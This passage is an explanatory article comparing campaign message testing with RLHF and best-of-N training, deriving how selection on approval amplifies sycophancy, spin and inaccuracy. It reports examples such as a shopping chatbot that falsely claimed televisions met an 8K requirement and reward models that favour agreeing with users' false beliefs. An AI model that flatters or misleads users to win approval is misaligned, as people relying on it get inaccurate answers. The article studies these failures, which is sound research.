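# What political message testing shows about training language models on audience approval

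## How campaigns test messages and how language models learn from approval

In a message test, a political campaign shows different messages to sample audiences before paying to broadcast any of them, and then runs the one that scores best. Companies that build language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, do something similar. They have a model write several responses to the same request, collect judgments on which response is better, and adjust the model so that it writes more like the preferred ones. An approval signal is any measure of audience reaction used to select messages or train a model, such as a rating, a choice, a click, or a change of opinion. Accurate statements often win more approval, since people mark down statements they know to be wrong. But people may approve of an inaccurate statement if they cannot tell that it is wrong, or if they would rather hear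 it than the truth.

Campaigns test messages to find ones that persuade, while the makers of an assistant usually want it to inform. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) describes a main goal of politicians and their advertising experts as winning over people who would otherwise vote for someone else. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an effort to make OpenAI's models helpful, honest and harmless. An advertisement that moves voters by misleading them has therefore still done what the campaign tested it for, but an assistant that earns a high rating by misleading its user has failed by its makers' own standard, because they used the rating only as a proxy for real help.

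### An advertisement in a message test

Political consultants used to show prospective ads to a small focus group, listen to the feedback and follow their instincts, according to *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising* (Lempinen, 2024). Over the past decade, campaigns have increasingly turned to randomized experiments. Hewitt and colleagues obtained an archive of 146 of these experiments from the testing company Swayable, and they describe the testing procedure in detail.

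Suppose a Senate campaign has five finished videos and wants to air one. It uploads all five to Swayable and specifies which voters it cares about, such as those in a single state. Swayable recruits respondents online and asks their age, party and other details. Software then randomly assigns each respondent to watch one of the five ads or a placebo, which is a public service video on a subject such as smoking or texting while driving. Afterwards, everyone rates from 0 to 10 how likely they are to vote for the candidate. Often they also say how favorably they feel toward the candidate.

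Analysts convert the answers to a scale of 0 to 100 and compare each ad's average with the placebo group's. A message's persuasive effect is the difference in opinion or vote intention between people who saw it and a control group. If viewers of one ad average 53 and the placebo group averages 51, the ad's persuasive effect is two percentage points. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, so the ad is the likely cause of the difference.

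The campaign then airs the ad with the highest estimate, which may not be the ad with the largest effect. Swayable's tests had on average between about 350 and 720 respondents per ad, depending on the year and the type of race, and averages from groups of that size vary by chance. The two questions also don't measure whether the ad was accurate, which respondents have little way to check before they answer. According to Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026*, the company ran tests for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

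People in politics also use "testing" for several other methods, which measure different reactions. A focus group records what people say about an ad in front of a moderator and one another. Dialsmith's *5 best practices for honing political messaging* explains the dial test, in which the group watches a video and turns handheld dials to record its reactions from moment to moment. That can show which line people liked, but not whether the video changed anyone's vote. A randomized survey experiment like Swayable's measures a difference in stated vote intention shortly after viewing.

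An A/B test sends two versions of an email or online ad to random parts of a real audience and counts what people do, such as clicking or donating. It measures behavior rather than survey answers, but the people who act on a campaign's own mailing list are mostly supporters already. The gains can be slight. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,964 website-design experiments in which the average effect was practically zero, with modest variation.

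These measures can give different results for the same ad. *The Rise of Scientifically Optimized Creative* (2019), an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, describes "Mirrors", a 2016 ad for Hillary Clinton built on Donald Trump's remarks about women. The ad reportedly did very well in focus groups, where nobody could imagine condoning the remarks, but a randomized trial found that Clinton lost ground among people who saw it. The article's writer heard this secondhand, so it is an illustration more than evidence. The difference makes sense, though, because disapproving of what Trump said and deciding to vote for Clinton are separate reactions, and the focus groups mainly captured the disapproval.

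### A response in training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush and then runs on into fragments of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the worst of this behavior. People or existing models write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to reproduce them.

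Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds information about which of the model's own answers people prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers an audience will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and Lambert treats the InstructGPT recipe as the standard one.

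One of their example requests asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. The model writes four to nine responses, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. One of about 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, ranks them. Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair records which response the contractor preferred.

Nobody could read every response in a long training run, which is why the reward model is needed. It gives each response a single score, r, and its training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices according to this rule:

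P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each response should win half the time, and if A leads by two points, it should win about 88 percent of the time. These predictions are often wrong, partly because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the others about 70 percent of the time.

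Next, the model writes a response to a new request, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person rates anything at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels. They also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgment, and training a model to maximize its score without restraint can produce responses far from anything the raters would endorse.

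*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines the training goal as the average reward minus 1/β times the distance from the starting model. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so β sets the optimization pressure, or how strongly training or selection favors high-scoring outputs over what the model would have produced anyway.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The company decides how much weight to give users' approval.

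### Best-of-N selection

Engineers can also use a reward model in a simpler way that leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If engineers then fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring candidates, Lambert calls the procedure rejection sampling. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more candidates per request.

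A campaign that tests five ads and airs the one that scores best is doing best-of-N selection, with N equal to five. Consultants produce the ads, and survey respondents score them. If the consultants then base next month's ads on this month's winner, the campaign is doing something close to rejection sampling.

Campaigns test every message on real respondents, while labs mostly rely on a reward model's prediction of what people would say. Campaigns also pay much more for each draft than labs do, since a language model can generate another response for almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues, drawing on input from practitioners, estimate that an ad costs $15,000 to produce and $2.50 per respondent to test. Five ads would therefore cost $75,000 to make, but testing them with 500 viewers each and a placebo group of 500 would cost only $7,500.

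N, the number of candidate drafts, measures the optimization pressure here. With one draft there is no selection, and as N grows the winner comes from higher in the range of scores. Any trait overrepresented among the top-scoring drafts becomes more common among the winners than it was among all the drafts. Shapira and colleagues express this relation as a covariance.

### Seven approval signals

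Seven kinds of approval signal recur in campaigning and in model training. They differ in who judges, what that person knows, and when.

| Signal | Who judges | What the judge knows | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by hired raters | Contractors following written instructions | The request and the responses, but little about the person who asked | Right after reading |
| Thumbs from users | The person who asked | Their own aims, but often not the right answer | During the conversation, if they bother |
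| Choice between two messages | A rater, user or voter | Both versions, side by side | Right after reading both |
| Measured opinion change | Nobody rates the message; respondents report their own views | What they believed already and what the message added | Usually soon after the message |
| Clicks or donations | Recipients, by acting | What the email or ad shows them | On the spot, before any result |
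| Simulated reactions | A language model playing a voter, customer or user | What its prompt contains and what it absorbed in training | During training or selection |
| Judgment after the consequences | A user or evaluator who learns the outcome | The message and how the resulting decision turned out | After the outcome, real or simulated |

Hired raters judge responses on behalf of users. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to consider truthfulness and also to infer what the user intended, and acknowledged that the two could differ. Users know what they wanted, but they may also reward an answer for agreeing with them. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a request should also rate the responses.

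A choice between two messages shows only which one people preferred. On Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, an answer can win even when both are wrong.

Measuring opinion change doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of a message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations, covering 707 political issues, to predict how much a person's belief would change at each turn. A sound argument and an invented statistic can get the same score if the score depends only on opinion change.

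A simulated audience consists of language models prompted to react as voters, customers, jurors or users would. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a small OpenAI model play 20 people with different personas, each of whom chose between two messages written for a candidate. The message most of them chose became training material. Simulated voters cost little and don't get tired, but they can't look anything up unless someone gives them a way to.

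The last signal in the table differs in when the rating is collected. Evaluators usually rate their satisfaction on the spot, but *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had them rate a shopping assistant after learning something about how the purchase turned out. The evaluators in the training runs were language models too, and the outcomes were simulated, so one signal can belong to two rows of the table.

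### Inaccuracy, spin and sycophancy

A message can win approval and still be faulty in different ways. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper wants an 8K television, which has a very high screen resolution. The chatbot can read the specifications of the three sets on offer, which the shopper can't see. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot claimed that two of the sets met the requirement, when neither did. A false statement like this is an inaccuracy. A false statement may also be a fabrication, meaning a factual claim with no basis in the material the speaker had.

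Suppose the chatbot had praised the sharp picture and low price of one set but left out the resolution. Every sentence might be true, and the shopper would still think the set was suitable. This is spin, which means selecting, framing or stretching claims to move the audience toward a conclusion the evidence does not support. Liang and colleagues use "positive illusion" for a mixture of the two faults, in which a model invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

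Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the person addressed at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. If the shopper remarks that a 4K screen surely shows 8K films in full detail, and the chatbot agrees, it is being sycophantic. Sycophancy differs from spin because the conclusion comes from the listener rather than the speaker. Some researchers also count flattery that involves no factual error. Shapira and colleagues measure only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

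Inaccuracy, spin and sycophancy call for different checks. A checker can catch an inaccuracy by comparing the statement with the record. To catch spin, the checker has to ask what the speaker left out and what a reasonable listener would conclude. To catch sycophancy, the checker needs to know what the user believed. The most direct method is to ask the model the same question with and without mentioning that belief and see whether the answer changes.

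## When selecting on approval moves messages away from the truth

Choosing the drafts that an audience likes best makes messages less accurate only if misleading drafts tend to score higher than sound ones. Shapira and colleagues proved an exact version of this for language models. Their proof assumes very little about what a draft is, so it also applies to a campaign that writes several ads and airs the one that scores best.

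### How selection changes the misleading share

For any given request, a model has some probability of writing each possible response. Let g equal 1 if a response misleads and 0 if it is sound, so that the average of g is the misleading share, and let r be the response's score. RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model based on KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ. Under the ideal trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where e is about 2.718 and β is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

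The new misleading share is therefore the average of g × e^(βr) over the starting model's responses, divided by Z, which is the average of e^(βr) over the same responses. Subtracting the old share leaves:

change in misleading share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Z is always positive, so the misleading share rises exactly when the average weight e^(βr) of misleading responses is higher than the average across all responses that the model already writes. The proof holds whatever kind of response g marks, including flattery, spin, excessive length or the agreement with false beliefs that Shapira and colleagues study.

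Suppose 20 percent of drafts are misleading and score 1, and the other 80 percent are sound and score 0. At β = 1, a misleading draft has a weight of 2.718 and a sound one has a weight of 1, so Z is 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.344. The misleading share after training is 0.544 divided by 1.344, about 40 percent. At β = 2, the weight of a misleading draft is 7.389 and the share rises to about 65 percent. If both kinds of draft had the same score, their weights would be equal and the share would stay at 20 percent at any β.

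The odds of a misleading draft start at one to four, and each unit of β multiplies them by 2.718. Two rounds of training at β = 1, with the second starting from the result of the first, therefore produce the same odds as a single round at β = 2. The multiplier depends only on the product of β and the score gap, so a gap a tenth as large has the same effect when β is ten times as large.

For a fault that a response either has or lacks, the change can also be written as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the starting share of faulty responses, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. The change is zero when the model never or always commits the fault, because p(1 − p) is then zero. If a model gives the right answer whatever the user believes, for example, there are no sycophantic responses to select. Likewise, if a campaign's five ads are all accurate, or all mislead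 in the same way, testing them cannot make the winner more or less accurate than the rest. Accuracy can then change only when the consultants write new drafts.

Best-of-N selection has its own formula:

change in misleading share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

A draft's rank, U, is the share of possible drafts that score no higher than it does. The draft beats one rival with probability U and all N − 1 rivals with probability U^(N−1). The factor N is there because any of the N drafts could be the winner. This formula is exact apart from ties, whereas the RLHF formula describes an ideal that real training algorithms only approach.

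If 20 percent of drafts are misleading and these always outscore sound ones, best-of-10 selection picks a sound draft only when all ten are sound. That happens 11 percent of the time, so it picks a misleading draft 89 percent of the time. A campaign testing five ads under the same assumptions would air a misleading one 67 percent of the time. Real message tests select less strongly than this, because an ad's measured rank depends partly on which respondents happened to see it, and that chance is unrelated to accuracy.

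### When extreme scores reverse the direction

Under weak selection pressure, the change in the misleading share is roughly β × Cov(g, r), and its direction depends only on whether misleading messages score higher on average than the others. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap, which in their setting is the average score of responses that agree with a false belief minus the average score of responses that correct it. If the gap is positive, a little optimization increases sycophancy.

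Stronger pressure can have the opposite effect. The weight e^(βr) grows exponentially with the score r, so at high β a few exceptional responses can outweigh all the ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every faulty response scores 1, and sound responses score 0 except for a rare few that score much higher. The third row of the table gives an example in which one sound draft in ten scores 3. The last row swaps the scores of the sound and faulty drafts.

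| Scores | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading drafts 1, sound drafts 0 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| All drafts equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Misleading drafts 1; sound drafts 0, but one in ten scores 3 | 20% | 23% | 19% | 4% |
| Sound drafts 1; misleading drafts 0, but one in ten scores 3 | 20% | 17% | 21% | 58% |

The percentages show the share of drafts that are misleading after training. In the last row, the average misleading draft scores only 0.3, well below the sound drafts, so gentle training reduces the misleading share. At β = 2, however, the few misleading drafts that people love dominate the output. A developer who checked only at β = 0.5 would conclude that the approval signal favored honesty.

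Best-of-N selection can reverse too, although it uses only the order of the scores and not the gaps between them. With the scores in the third row, a misleading draft wins 47 percent of the time among five drafts, 40 percent among ten and 19 percent among twenty, because a larger batch is more likely to include a sound draft with an exceptionally high score. An audit of an approval signal therefore has to examine the top-scoring drafts, under about as much selection pressure as the developer or campaign will apply.

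### How raters' choices create the gap

Under the standard rule for fitting a reward model to raters' choices, the difference between two responses' scores is ln(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that raters prefer the first, where P is the probability that they do. If raters choose a misleading response over a sound one 73 percent of the time, the gap is 1, as in the first row of the table. If they choose it 55 percent of the time, the gap is only 0.2. At β = 5, though, that slight preference would also lift the misleading share from 20 percent to 40.

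A reward model can learn to favor agreement only from mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correcting response. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the average log-odds, over these pairs, that raters choose the agreeing response. When raters' choices fit the standard rule, this bias equals the mean reward gap.

The bias is an average of log-odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose four-fifths of agreeing responses beat a correction 65 percent of the time, and the remaining fifth are so fawning that they win only 5 percent of the time. Agreeing responses then win 53 percent of all mixed comparisons, yet their average score is about 0.09 lower than the corrections' average. A strong dislike of crude flattery can therefore keep the average gap negative even if raters mildly prefer ordinary agreement. But ordinary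 agreement is still in the upper range of scores, so stronger selection would favor it.

Real choices do not always fit a rule that gives each response a single score. For such cases, the paper proves a weaker guarantee that the gap is positive if the bias exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is three percentage points, the guarantee requires a bias above 0.33, roughly what a steady 58 percent win rate for agreement would produce. Below that level, the gap could be positive or negative. In one constructed example with four responses, the bias is 0.32 but the gap is slightly negative.

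The bias is toward whatever the user believes. It can favor agreement with someone who thinks climate change is a hoax and also with someone who thinks the opposite. Adding more examples from the other side of an issue does not remove the bias, because both sets of examples reward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might lean this way. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive even without sharing the user's false belief, or may share that belief and mark down the correction as an error. They call the second reason self-agreement, and if it matters much, it should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. They conjecture, but did not test, that reward models and assistants trained on such ratings become more sycophantic than those trained on strangers' ratings.

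Developers do collect ratings of this kind. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries judged responses to preset requests, then to requests they wrote themselves. Comparing the two halves would be suggestive at best, because the questions differ, everyone did their own last, and the instructions told people throughout to rely solely on their own opinions, which encourages them to favor answers they agree with in both halves. In a clean test, a stranger and the person who wrote the question would rate the same pair of answers.

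Raters can also introduce biases unrelated to what the user believes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same amplification argument to changes in the rater's state. It proposes an audit to detect these changes, since they would leave a different pattern in the data than a preference for agreement would.

### Measured gaps in public reward models

To measure how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another, the user replies to the model's answer by saying that it doesn't seem right and asking whether the model is sure.

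They generated 128 responses to each of these prompts. Half came from a model told to support the user's stance, and half from the same model told to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then scored all the responses.

The agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The rate was a little higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar across the three reward models, so larger models did no better within this range of sizes. Training on these reward models would push an assistant toward the truth on most prompts and away from it on a large minority.

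The exact percentage is less certain. The instruction to support the user probably also made the responses warmer and more assured, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so style may explain part of the gap. At least one prompt, a question about the assistant's favorite color that suggests blue, has no false belief to correct. Companies also often use larger, private reward models trained on other data.

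The researchers next tested whether the gap predicts how selection changes sycophancy. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and had a different language model answer them without any instruction to agree or correct. From each batch of N answers, they kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

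The prediction succeeded partly because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. But it measured the gap on one model's instructed responses and picked winners from another model's spontaneous ones, so the prediction could still have failed if the two sets had differed enough. A version of the second model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the original across the whole set of prompts. That comparison involves only one pair of models, so it is weaker evidence than the sorted prompts.

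### Subtracting the reward for agreement

If a score gap causes the problem, a developer can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces, among models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model. They prove that exactly one such model exists. A developer can produce it with ordinary RLHF by replacing the score r with r − λA on requests that contain a false belief, where A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

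The right λ follows from the weights. Before training, the odds of agreement are p to 1 − p. Training with the penalty changes them to p × m₁ × e^(−βλ) against (1 − p) × m₀. The two sets of odds are equal when e^(βλ) = m₁/m₀, which gives:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the first row of the table, λ is 1 at every level of pressure, because subtracting one point removes the misleading drafts' lead. In the last row, no penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but at β = 2 the right penalty is about 0.86. A developer who changes the optimization pressure may therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

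Calculating a separate penalty for every request would take too much computation, so a developer would use one value of λ for all requests. This keeps agreement level on average, but it may still rise on some requests and fall on others. The penalty also isn't designed to reduce agreement below its starting level, so a model that agreed with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before RLHF will still do so 20 percent of the time afterward.

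The larger difficulty is finding A, which requires a detector that recognizes agreement, perhaps another language model acting as judge or a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. People often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a response can endorse a belief through what it mentions. A detector will therefore sometimes misclassify a soft endorsement as neutral. Training will then favor soft endorsements, because they receive the reward for agreement without the penalty, and this might make the model's sycophancy more like spin.

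The formula also applies the penalty only where the user is wrong, so using it requires a way to identify those cases. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder version reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### When an official who knows better follows opinion

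Political scientists and economists have studied a related problem with elected officials in place of language models. An official often knows better than voters which policy will serve them, but needs their approval to stay in office. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of this situation in 2001. They define pandering as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them while knowing that a different one would be better (quoted in Snyder 2011).

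Shotts's example is Earl Warren, who ran for reelection as governor of California in 1950 against an opponent who made an issue of Communist infiltration. Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear a loyalty oath, though seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show he knew that the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and was unlikely to work. But Warren may have credited himself in hindsight with better judgment than he had at the time, so the case illustrates the idea without proving that he pandered.

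*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) gives a simple version of the theory. In each of two terms, the official in office chooses between two actions. Voters think one of the actions is probably right. The official knows which one is right but may not share the voters' interests. She values both getting her way and staying in office, and δ is the value of a second term relative to the value of getting her way in the first.

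Suppose δ is greater than 1 and voters cannot learn before the election whether the first decision was right. The official then chooses the popular action whatever she knows, even if she shares the voters' interests. If the popular action is right 60 percent of the time and 80 percent of officials share the voters' interests, a pandering official makes on average 0.6 right decisions in her first term and 0.8 in her second, when she faces no further election. The total of 1.4 is better than the 1.2 that voters would get by deciding everything themselves, but worse than the 1.6 they would get from an official who never faced election, because the pandering official has no reason to use her knowledge in her first term.

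If δ is less than 1, officials do what they prefer, and voters can learn something from their choices. With the same numbers, an official who takes the popular action has an 86 percent chance of sharing the voters' interests, and one who takes the unpopular action has a 73 percent chance. A new official would have an 80 percent chance, so sensible voters keep officials who take the popular action and dismiss those who take the unpopular one, including some who were right. An audience can therefore be sensible and still punish an unwelcome truth, because, given what the audience knows, an unwelcome claim is weak evidence against the speaker.

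Maskin and Tirole also let the official choose what to find out. An official who needs approval has less reason to investigate the facts, since she may lose her job by acting on them, and more reason to commission polls. Message tests, like polls, provide information about the audience rather than the facts. Maskin and Tirole concede that their model probably overstates how wasteful polling is, because they assume that public opinion contains no information about the right decision.

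### What changes when the audience learns the outcome

Now let q be the probability that voters learn before the election whether the decision was right. Consider an official who shares the voters' interests and knows that the unpopular action is right. If she panders, voters keep her unless they find out, which has probability 1 − q. If she does the right thing, they keep her only if they find out, which has probability q. Pandering therefore improves her chance of reelection by 1 − 2q, and it costs her the satisfaction of doing what she prefers. Universal pandering can last only while

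δ(1 − 2q) > 1

If a second term is worth twice as much to an official as getting her way (δ = 2), this requires q to be below 1/4. When q is between 1/4 and 1/2, officials who share the voters' interests choose the right action, while the others mostly follow their own preferences but sometimes choose the right action when it is also popular. Once q passes 1/2, an equilibrium exists in which every official chooses the right action, including those who don't share the voters' interests. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the officials are still trying to please voters, who may now know the outcome.

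The model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts leads to similar predictions about timing. Shotts explains in *Political Machinations* (Chipman, 2016) that new officeholders have time for the public to come around to an unpopular policy, so they may gain nothing by pandering. As the election approaches, voters are less likely to see a policy's results before they vote, and pandering becomes more attractive. It is also most attractive in a close race, because a politician who is far ahead can risk an unpopular policy, and one who is far behind may need to gamble that such a policy will be proved right.

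Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. Newswise reports that presidents followed public opinion most closely when reelection was near, and that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. Both patterns fit the theory. However, the study measured whether presidents followed public opinion, and following it is pandering only if the president believed the public was wrong.

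Giving voters more information does not always reduce pandering. In a 2010 model by Scott Ashworth and Shotts, which Snyder describes, voters reelect an official who took the popular action unless someone proves it wrong, but reelect one who took the unpopular action only if someone proves it right. News media usually reduce pandering by informing voters, but they make mistakes, and an official who expects unfair criticism of a sound but unpopular policy may choose the popular one instead. A fact-checker who is right most of the time could discourage true but surprising statements in the same way.

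Maskin and Tirole add that people who evaluate officials should not need the public's approval, because needing it would give them a reason to pander too. They suggest that newspapers and television networks pander in much the same way when they confirm their audiences' prejudices.

The earlier example about drafts can also show the effect of discovery. Suppose a misleading draft scores one point more than a sound one if raters don't know the truth, and one point less if they do. If raters know the truth with probability q and the reward model learns the average score, the misleading draft's average advantage is again 1 − 2q. At β = 1, a misleading share that starts at 20 percent goes to 40 percent when raters never know the truth, 29 percent when they know it a quarter of the time, and 13 percent when they know it three-quarters of the time. It stays at 20 percent when they know it half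 the time. Maskin and Tirole's official has a conscience, or at least preferences of her own, which can hold her back even when q is fairly low. Nothing similar restrains selection, so any q below one half raises the misleading share.

Selecting on approval can also favor misleading messages when nobody knows they are misleading. The official in these models, by contrast, knows the right answer and decides to ignore it. A language model, or a consultant who has written five honest drafts of an ad, may not know which draft is misleading, but the audience will still score that draft higher if it appeals more. Giving the writer accurate information does not solve the problem unless it changes the drafts or how the audience scores them.

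None of these models can determine whether misleading drafts appeal more, or by how much. The sign and size of that correlation depend on the audience, the subject and the approval signal, and can differ between requests, as they did for the public reward models. Measuring the correlation requires the audience's judgment of every draft and an accuracy judgment from someone who can check it. Rejected drafts must be included, because the covariance is calculated across everything the campaign or the model might have used. A study of broadcast ads alone could find that many of them mislead, but it couldn't show whether testing made them more misleading or the consultants wrote them that way.

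## What campaigns' own experiments select for

Campaigns' message tests provide half of that measurement, because they record how an audience reacts to the losing drafts as well as the winner. Hewitt and colleagues analyzed a Swayable archive of 146 experiments that campaigns ran during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments tested 617 video ads from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns usually keep such results private and may release only the ones that suit them. Hewitt and colleagues avoided that problem by obtaining every Swayable experiment on video ads for or against a candidate, whatever the result.

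The archive is also politically one-sided, since every ad supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican. Four of the article's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, and Luke Hewitt worked there for part of 2020. The academic authors had a contract that let them publish whatever they found, and they filed their analysis plans in advance. Still, a company that sells tests benefits from the finding that testing is worth the money, so it is worth calculating separately how much a campaign can gain.

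### How much the ads differed

Watching one ad raised support for the Democrat by an average of 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 "downballot" races (for offices below the presidency), and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The 2018 average is the least certain because some of those surveys offered a "no opinion" answer. People in the placebo group chose it more often, perhaps because they had never heard of the candidate. Leaving out the people who chose it can shift all the estimates in an experiment together, but it should not change which ad comes first.

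For selection, the differences between ads matter more than the average effect. Measured effects would differ by chance even if all the ads were equally persuasive, so Hewitt and colleagues estimated how much chance variation to expect and attributed the rest to real differences. The standard deviation of the true effects, a measure of their spread, was 1.4 points in 2018, 0.5 in the 2020 downballot races and 0.3 in the presidential race. (The article's text gives 1.5 for 2018, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) Because the average effects are also small, an ad one standard deviation better than average is roughly 50 percent more persuasive than the average ad.

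Part of this spread comes from differences between races, however, and a campaign can choose only among its own ads. Within single experiments, the standard deviations were 1.26, 0.37 and 0.33 points. The downballot figure is so uncertain that the ads within each downballot experiment may all have been equally persuasive.

### Traits that predicted little

Political scientists and consultants have many theories about what makes an ad persuasive. To test them, research assistants watched the videos and rated up to 30 features, including tone, emotion, the messenger, production quality and the use of facts. The table gives estimates from the *Online Appendix* (2024) of how much more persuasive ads with a given feature were, in points of vote intention.

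| Feature of the ad | 2018 | 2020 downballot | 2020 presidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to anger | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Asks viewers outright to vote for the candidate | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Has a Republican messenger | not rated | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Has a politician as messenger | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Has a positive tone | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gives facts about a candidate | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Gives facts about policy | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
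| Cites a source for its facts | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

A consultant who made angry ads in 2020 because of the 2018 results would have gained little. Pushiness was the only feature with a statistically significant link in the same direction in every group of races for which assistants rated it. "Pushier" ads made people feel more favorable toward the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably change vote intention. Together, the main features explained between 0 and 39 percent of the variation in the ads' effects on vote intention, with 0 percent in the presidential race.

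Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency arises because voters' concerns shift and people interpret each ad in light of current events and the other ads they have seen. An ad about a candidate's experience may work well just after an opponent has attacked that experience but have no effect a month later.

Weak measurement probably contributed too. For example, the assistants often disagreed about which 2018 ads appealed to anger. But the results were just as inconsistent for features they rated reliably, such as whether the messenger was a politician. Campaigns also did not assign the features at random, so an angry ad may have succeeded for some other reason. The 2018 estimate for anger falls from 3.0 points to 1.0 once the analysis accounts for the other main features. And with 30 features to check, a few strong links would appear by chance.

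Message tests in these elections therefore selected for whatever worked on a particular audience at the time, not consistently for anger, attacks or any other trait on the list. An unlisted trait could still have mattered a great deal, since the listed ones left most of the variation unexplained.

### How much a test can gain

Suppose a campaign has five ads whose true effects follow a bell curve, and its test measures each effect perfectly. The best ad's effect would be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With the full spread of effects, the best ad would beat the average one by about 1.65 points in the 2018 races and 0.4 points in the presidential race. With the spread found within single experiments, the 2018 gain would be about 1.5 points.

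Real tests also contain chance error. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects and σ the standard deviation of the error in each ad's result. The campaign sees only the two combined, and picks the ad with the highest total. On average:

winner's measured lead over the average ad = 1.16 × √(τ² + σ²)

winner's true lead over the average ad = 1.16 × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

More measurement error makes the winning ad's true lead smaller and its measured lead larger. The winning ad is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, perhaps because its viewers happened to like the candidate already. On average, the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its measured lead is real, where τ² is the variance of the ads' true effects and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

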